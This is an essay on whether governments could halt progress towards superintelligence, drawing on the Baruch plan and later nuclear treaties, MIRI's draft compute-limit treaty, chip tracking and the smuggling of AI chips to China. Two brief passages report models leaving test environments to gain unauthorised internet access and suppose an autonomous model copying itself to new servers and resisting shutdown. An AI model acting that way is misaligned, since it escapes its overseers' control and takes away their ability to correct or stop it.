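The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, says that the test effectively ended the chance to create a central atomic authority. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

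If Stalin would never have agreed to international control, the talks had no chance of preventing a second nuclear power. Force was hardly more promising. Several American generals favoured preventive war, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten it, but the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. By August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, it may therefore already have been too late to prevent a second nuclear power. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone had one, though nobody can know whether that would have worked.

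The political obstacle proved less permanent. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the two superpowers and most other countries agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without them accepted international inspections of their nuclear material. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports one explanation for the timing, which is that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

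The superpowers took decades to let each other's inspectors in. Their first agreements to limit long-range weapons, in the 1970s, relied on satellites for verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories, while Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. The Soviet refusal to admit foreign inspectors had looked immovable in 1946, but it ended about forty years later with the INF treaty, while the two countries were still adversaries.

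Such progress can also be undone. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

These later treaties could manage the arms race but not restore a world with one nuclear power or none. They were possible because the weapons had remained fairly easy to control. A bomb still needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually come from large plants, and missiles are large enough to be counted. Forty years of delay had made the world more dangerous, but there were still plants and missiles to inspect.

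States might not have that long to agree on controls for AI. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 10 in ten years. If American and Chinese leaders changed their minds about inspection after forty years, as Soviet leaders did, almost every office could by then have enough computing power to train such a model.

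### Waiting for a crisis

Some researchers think AI policy will move only after a disaster. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call international coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to bind by treaty an industry it could regulate at home, and China will not give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. These are mostly reasons why governments do not want an agreement, so a shock that changed what they wanted could change the outcome, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect.

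The two main precedents cited are the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Chernobyl led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis produced the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. The failures discussed include the response to COVID-19, which killed millions of people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic, and climate agreements, which still fall short of the problem.

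They infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting agreement if it harms all the major powers, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Even then, the opportunity is brief because public and political attention shifts and old interests regain their influence.

The 1946 plan fits this account quite well. It followed a world war and the destruction of two cities, but only one country had the bomb and the UN Commission was only a few months old. The plan's history also shows a danger that those conditions leave out, which is that a disaster can push rivals to speed up. The bombing of Hiroshima frightened people into proposing international control, but it also led Stalin to accelerate his own programme. An AI disaster could do both if it showed what AI can do to an enemy. An accident that hurt the country responsible, as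 Chernobyl did, would give rivals less reason to accelerate their own programmes.

The precedents also required smaller sacrifices than a halt would. After Chernobyl, countries agreed to notify each other of accidents and to help in emergencies, but they kept their reactors. After 2008, banks had to hold more capital but went on lending. No state gave up something it believed would decide its contest with a rival. It is therefore reasonable to expect a serious AI accident to lead to reporting duties and safety standards, but the case for expecting a halt is much weaker.

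A crisis helps only if governments can still act on the resolve it creates. At the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, an international atomic agency had existed for almost thirty years, and everyone knew where the reactors were. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had authority over the banks. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance. Their model is a US-led draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which was ready years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down a group of refrigerant gases.

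Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend more investment in hardware controls and monitoring. For a halt, this is probably more urgent than drafting a treaty in advance, because a draft doesn't help governments find chips that nobody has recorded. Even with a text ready, governments that began counting chips only after a disaster could run out of time.

Some crises would also come too late. If a model that anyone could run on a few chips caused a disaster, many governments might then want to halt new training, but that would not remove the model. Governments that wait for a crisis are therefore gambling that the first one big enough to change their minds will come from a system they can still control.

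AI incidents less severe than Hiroshima may not create enough political pressure. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, discusses reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The reports alarmed Washington but, according to the essay, were too ambiguous and too remote from most people's lives to sustain that pressure. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and the world cannot wait for one, according to the essay.

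### How AI differs from the bomb

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy. Hatz defends the analogies, arguing that even where they fail, they show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments owned and funded nuclear technology in its first decades. A president could have ordered the American bomb programme to stop. To stop AI, a government must also overcome resistance from firms with money and lawyers. International bodies are poorly equipped to help because, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out, they are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, or even opposed to it.

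AI also has far more commercial value than atomic energy had in 1946, when nobody knew whether nuclear power would be profitable. The Authority would have taken over an industry with few customers, whereas a halt to AI would disappoint investors and users in almost every part of the economy.

The most serious difference may be that AI models can be copied. The committee that oversaw Barnard and colleagues estimated in its covering letter that the secrets disclosed in the first negotiations might save a capable country as much as one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The consultants thought that nobody could give a reliable estimate. Such a country would still have needed uranium and enormous plants, whereas a stolen AI model is already the finished product. Training chips are scarce and traceable enough to play roughly the role of uranium, but a trained model is closer to clay,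 which the consultants were glad they did not have to control.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. This made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits later. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, beyond which more capability adds much less, so the mutual vulnerability that may have made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible might never develop.

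A halt to AI would be easier in some ways than the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that relations between the great powers were more zero-sum in 1946 than in 2021, and that the powers knew less about each other. A halt would also not require either side to destroy its existing systems, which was the hardest step in the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko. The order of steps would still be an issue, though, because a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power. China might well see it as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan, especially if China had to open its data centers first.

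Finally, Truman could keep his stockpile of atomic bombs without fearing that it would escape control and harm the United States, so he had little reason to give it up unless the Soviet Union did something in return. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. If they are right, the leading country has a reason to stop that Truman did not have.

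## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and what would make it unworkable

The most detailed plan for halting AI would do so by controlling chips, much as the consultants of 1946 wanted to control the atomic bomb by controlling uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely, which might take decades.

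The drafters are advocates. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and Scher and colleagues choose strict limits wherever the evidence is thin. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. The draft is still useful to readers who reject MIRI's view of the risk, because it spells out what a halt would require. We can then ask which of those requirements governments might lose the ability to meet.

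### What the draft would ban and what it would permit

The draft limits training by the amount of compute it uses.

| Training run | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Either kind | From 10²² FLOP up to the ban | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Either kind | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

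A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Governments could not recall models with public weights, so the draft lets people keep running them and bans only large modifications.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training or say how much compute a dangerous model would need. The figures are therefore cautious guesses, with some margin for better training methods. A Coalition Technical Body could propose new ones, and in an emergency its director could change them immediately for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree.

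A developer planning a training run between the limits would have to disclose its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The Technical Body could examine the model during training and order a pause.

The draft permits using today's AI models and researching specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. The Technical Body could also exempt projects such as self-driving cars from the compute ceiling.

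### Finding the chips and watching them

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the Technical Body certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

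The drafters chose the figure of 16 chips partly to fit the training limits, since a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a determined government could probably break the treaty's main limit undetected.

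How much small-scale cheating matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. On 1,000 of the same chips, that run would take at least 33 years. As long as training methods stayed the same, small-scale cheating would break the treaty without producing a better model than today's best.

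New chips are easier to track than old ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three firms make the specialized memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers even a complete halt in chip production feasible because so few plants exist. The draft would let production continue wherever inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to a declared data center, and the coalition could cap annual output.

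Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can restrict a cluster to inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the results match. Monitoring devices inside the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need access to the sites, and operators who could not prove what their chips were doing would have to switch them off.

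Slow connections may not remain an obstacle to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but if the technique scales, inspectors will lose one of their simplest ways to tell training from inference.

### Research limits, inspections and force

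Better training methods could make it possible to train a dangerous model on a small cluster, so the draft also restricts research. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI.

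These rules would be harder to verify than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware could work on a new approach without being noticed. In the United States, a ban on publishing research might also violate the constitutional right to free speech. A similar question about nuclear secrets nearly reached the Supreme Court in 1979, but the government dropped the case. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes stronger inspections, in which American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies could read internal messages, code and records of compute use. These inspections would probably expose a company that cheated, but not a secret government laboratory.

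The draft therefore requires a country to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The two most important suspects could thus each block an inspection on their own soil, whereas Baruch refused to let any great power veto punishment. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

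Punishment would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, whether or not their owner had signed the treaty. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents attacks on the nuclear and weapons programmes of Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An air strike on an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries.

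According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, help ensure that it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards. It is hard to see what would make a superpower cooperate with this.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett's 2026 paper examines which developments could make a regime like this one unworkable. It describes 15 pathways in four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

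| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Inability to track existing chips; inability to track new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Development; release; release of autonomous models |
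| Political feasibility | AI company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

Distributed training links many small clusters in different places. Inference scaling gets better results from a finished model by running it for longer, which a limit on training compute does not prevent. An autonomous model could copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down.

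Three of the four reversible pathways are political, and all five of the almost irreversible ones are technical. A government can change its mind about inspectors, as the Soviet Union did before START, but it cannot undo the discovery of a better training method. Political failures can cause technical ones, though. In Barnett's analysis, company influence makes states more likely to refuse inspections. Those refusals can cause research restrictions to fail, which allows algorithmic progress to continue.

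The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. Barnett warns that a wide spread of AI chips might be "effectively irreversible", yet rates the problem in the table as only difficult to reverse. Barnett also gives little reason to think company influence is reversible, and expects AI companies to become richer and perhaps use their own systems to sway the public.

A dangerous model is almost impossible to undo, even if its developer regrets building it, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Inspectors who watch a company delete a model learn nothing about other copies, whereas a country that destroys a missile has one fewer. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves intermediate versions. Even complete logs of the training run would not prove that every copy had been deleted, because someone could extract the weights by measuring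 physical signals from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to do it.

To prove it had deleted a model, a country would have to show that no copy exists anywhere, which no number of inspections can do. Its rivals would have to monitor inference for as long as the model remained dangerous, probably even on small clusters. Someone might also have moved a copy off-site before the monitoring began.

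Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, which is why their draft can leave inference unrestricted. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, this assumption is already out of date.

### How quickly a training threshold becomes useless

Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability between threefold and 60-fold each year. Suppose that a dangerous model needs R times the permitted compute today and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The model will fall below the threshold after

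t = ln R / ln g years.

If R is 100, this takes about 4.2 years at a threefold yearly improvement and 13.5 months at a 60-fold one. The table also includes a slower 1.5-fold rate, chosen to illustrate research restrictions that work fairly well.

| Compute needed today, relative to the threshold | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 6.7 months |
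| 100 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 13.5 months |
| 1,000 times | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 20.2 months |

If progress is threefold a year, starting with a threshold ten times lower adds only 2.1 years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds 7.2 years if R is 100.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At threefold annual progress, the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The limit would therefore reach home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, or after about a year at 60-fold annual progress. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Without limits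 on research, their treaty would probably gain only a few years.

A halt might slow algorithmic progress even without such limits, because much AI research requires experiments on large clusters. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the threshold obsolete with little warning.

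### Chips that can't train and a pause in 2035

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Some of these chips could have the weights of an approved model built into their circuits. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years.

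Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want them because new models keep replacing old ones. Holliday, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive. The chip industry could therefore keep growing during a pause, which might weaken its opposition to one.

A hardwired pause should become easier to verify as the old training chips go out of service. The first few years would be the hardest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace the old ones. In the meantime, governments would have to find and monitor the existing chips, as under MIRI's treaty. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of those chips.

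They also say how long the pause can last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two after ten years, so a few chips missed by the census would be enough. A ten-year pause is plausible only if algorithmic progress becomes far slower than it has been.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a later pause in its scenario "AI 2040: Plan A". As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

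This schedule would give governments six years to prepare for the pause and let people benefit from much better AI. But models as good as the top human experts could presumably do AI research, which makes them catastrophically dangerous by Barnett's definition. Under Plan A, the pause would therefore begin only after a step that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. From the first day of the pause, inspectors would need to control how people used those models and trained new ones.

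Another problem, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, is that if the two countries keep adding computing power during the pause, each can cheat faster every year. If the total doubles annually and a cheater can always hide the same share of it, a secret training run that would take two years at the start of the pause would take about three weeks by the end. MIRI's cap on chip production or a switch to inference-only chips would reduce this danger.

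*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests a simpler stopgap for the United States alone. The government could require AI companies to use all their compute to run models for customers, leaving none for training. This could work quickly, but it would not restrain China.

### Whether every country has to join

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

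In a separate essay, MIRI argues that a coalition can still succeed without every country, as long as it controls the supply of advanced chips. MIRI assumes that the United States and China both join, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential steps in chipmaking. Countries outside the coalition could then not buy new chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. They could still rent computing power from members, but only under supervision. Members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters.

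The argument is fairly convincing for chips, although skeptics point out that export controls haven't stopped China. According to an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. But no other outsider has resources comparable to China's for building its own supply chain, and under MIRI's plan China would help enforce the controls.

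The argument is weaker for algorithms. MIRI concedes that researchers outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. At the faster rates of progress Barnett cites, it might take much less time, especially if the country obtained the weights of a strong model.

An opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, *The Perils of Pausing AI*, objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It credits American power and security guarantees, rather than the treaty, with preventing further spread. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that breaks the rules, but North Korea built the bomb anyway. The comparison is worse for MIRI than the critics suggest, because the world has survived four more nuclear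 powers, while Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would therefore be a failure by their standard.

### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A government that registers computing clusters, monitors training and keeps files on AI researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company will build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose to limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making them transparent and placing them under multilateral control.

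This reply works only if superintelligence is both near and controllable. If it is still far off, the world would be accepting surveillance now when there might have been time for gentler measures. If nobody can control superintelligence, it won't give anyone unrivalled power, so the case for the treaty rests on the risk of extinction instead. Multilateral control is also less reassuring when one of the two governments in charge is authoritarian.

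Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that a pause could also give companies more power, turning today's leading developers into privileged monopolists because no newcomer could train a competing model. Governments would have to regulate the developers' prices and terms, much as they do for electricity networks.

A halt would also forgo large benefits. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible gains from more advanced AI. Supporters of a halt answer that existing models would remain in use, and that companies have barely begun to apply them. This only partly answers the objection. Patients whose diseases only a better model could help cure would still be worse off, and a halt lasting decades would forgo far more than one lasting five years. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% risk of extinction justifies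 this loss. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or doubts that a halt would reduce it much, could reasonably disagree.

The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional rule. Governments would set thresholds in advance by deciding which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If companies crossed a threshold, governments would encourage them to shift resources into making further research safer or applying existing AI more widely. The world would keep benefiting from AI progress until there was evidence of danger. But, as Barnett warns, officials might recognise a threshold only after someone had crossed it. By then, they could no longer be sure of getting rid of the model involved.

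There is less disagreement about preparation. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips, keep chipmaking concentrated and develop ways to monitor how chips are used, none of which requires a halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether even slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they worry that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They still want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they ever needed one.

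## The spread of AI chips and the dispute over selling them to China

MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to find almost every AI chip. How hard that would be depends largely on where the chips have gone since October 2022, when the United States began restricting their sale to China. Officials designed these export controls to protect national security and the American lead in AI, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a researcher who calls them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips.

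### Rules and reversals

The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating power and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought almost 240,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by measuring performance density instead of connection speed, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's calculating power but fast memory that suits it to inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them.

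In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to lift the ban in return for 15% of the revenue, but Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reported that Beijing had by then banned the chip, citing security risks.

Much the same happened with the far stronger H200. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and that the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. The Institute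 for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow the export of up to a million chips to China.

China let in few of Nvidia's H200 chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and gave no reason. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more computing power than all the chips China had legally bought from foreign companies before.

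The newest American rule covers chips that never enter China. Previously, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad legally. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced US chips to a data center anywhere in the world has needed a licence if the center gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled exports of advanced model weights but was never enforced.

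### Nvidia's lobbying and Huang's testimony

Nvidia has fought most attempts in Congress to write such limits into law. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before any went to China. Nvidia said the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies replied, in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, that Nvidia had more willing buyers than chips, so every chip sold to China was one that another customer could not buy. The White House also opposed the bill, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill.

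In September 2026 Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to help weaken two more bills, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the H200 decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. This timing does not prove that the donation influenced the decision.

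American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He attributed this to "our customers' customers' customer", denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules, and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had nevertheless stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. Huang thus admitted that the manufacturer loses track of its chips after a few resales, which is important for anyone planning a halt.

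Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, on the same day, three bills cleared their last obstacle to inclusion in this year's defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H200. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

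### How many chips have reached China

Prosecutors have brought smuggling cases of very different sizes. In one Florida case, according to Fortune (2026), a fake property company helped send 400 A100s to China. Another case, against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, involves $2.5 billion of equipment. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian business, over more than $300 million of servers. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later.

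ChinaTalk combines smuggling with the other sources of China's computing power.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Mostly sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation from reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and estimated sales |
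| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known overseas clusters, scaled up for unknown ones |

The total of about 2.8 million would be roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. It leaves out the H200s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure is the average of two estimates. The first starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then scaled it up on the assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024,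 by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between 204 and 12,000.

The estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are fairly close, but they don't fully confirm each other because both draw on an earlier estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) based that estimate partly on 132 listings for banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces. A single new case can also change the results substantially. When ChinaTalk added the Supermicro indictment, its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

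Trade statistics offer more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Documentary proof covers much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China.

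### From chips to training runs

In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 1,000 chips take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and 100,000 chips take the same time to reach 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues' figures imply 12 days for 1,000 chips, but the chips would have to run at about their full rated speed. The table applies the same arithmetic to the estimates of missing chips, assuming that every chip works on one training run.

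| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 300: a typical grey-market order | 96 days | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 111,000: missing from Megaspeed | 6 hours | 26 days |
| 290,000: low estimate of smuggling | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| 660,000: median estimate | 1 hour | 4.4 days |

Smugglers' customers could not really combine all these chips, because many different buyers hold them and Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them. The first row is more realistic. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of 300 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in about three months. But if a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, such buyers pose little threat on their own.

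The Megaspeed case is more worrying. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and they may never have been together. If they were all in one place, their owner could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month.

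For a treaty, the uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled may be a bigger problem than the number itself. If China declared 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and opened every site that held them, American inspectors still could not rule out another 1.3 million, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. If the chips had been imported legally, inspectors could at least check China's declaration against Nvidia's sales records.

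### China's own production

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates this is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and will probably remain well behind TSMC until at least 2030.

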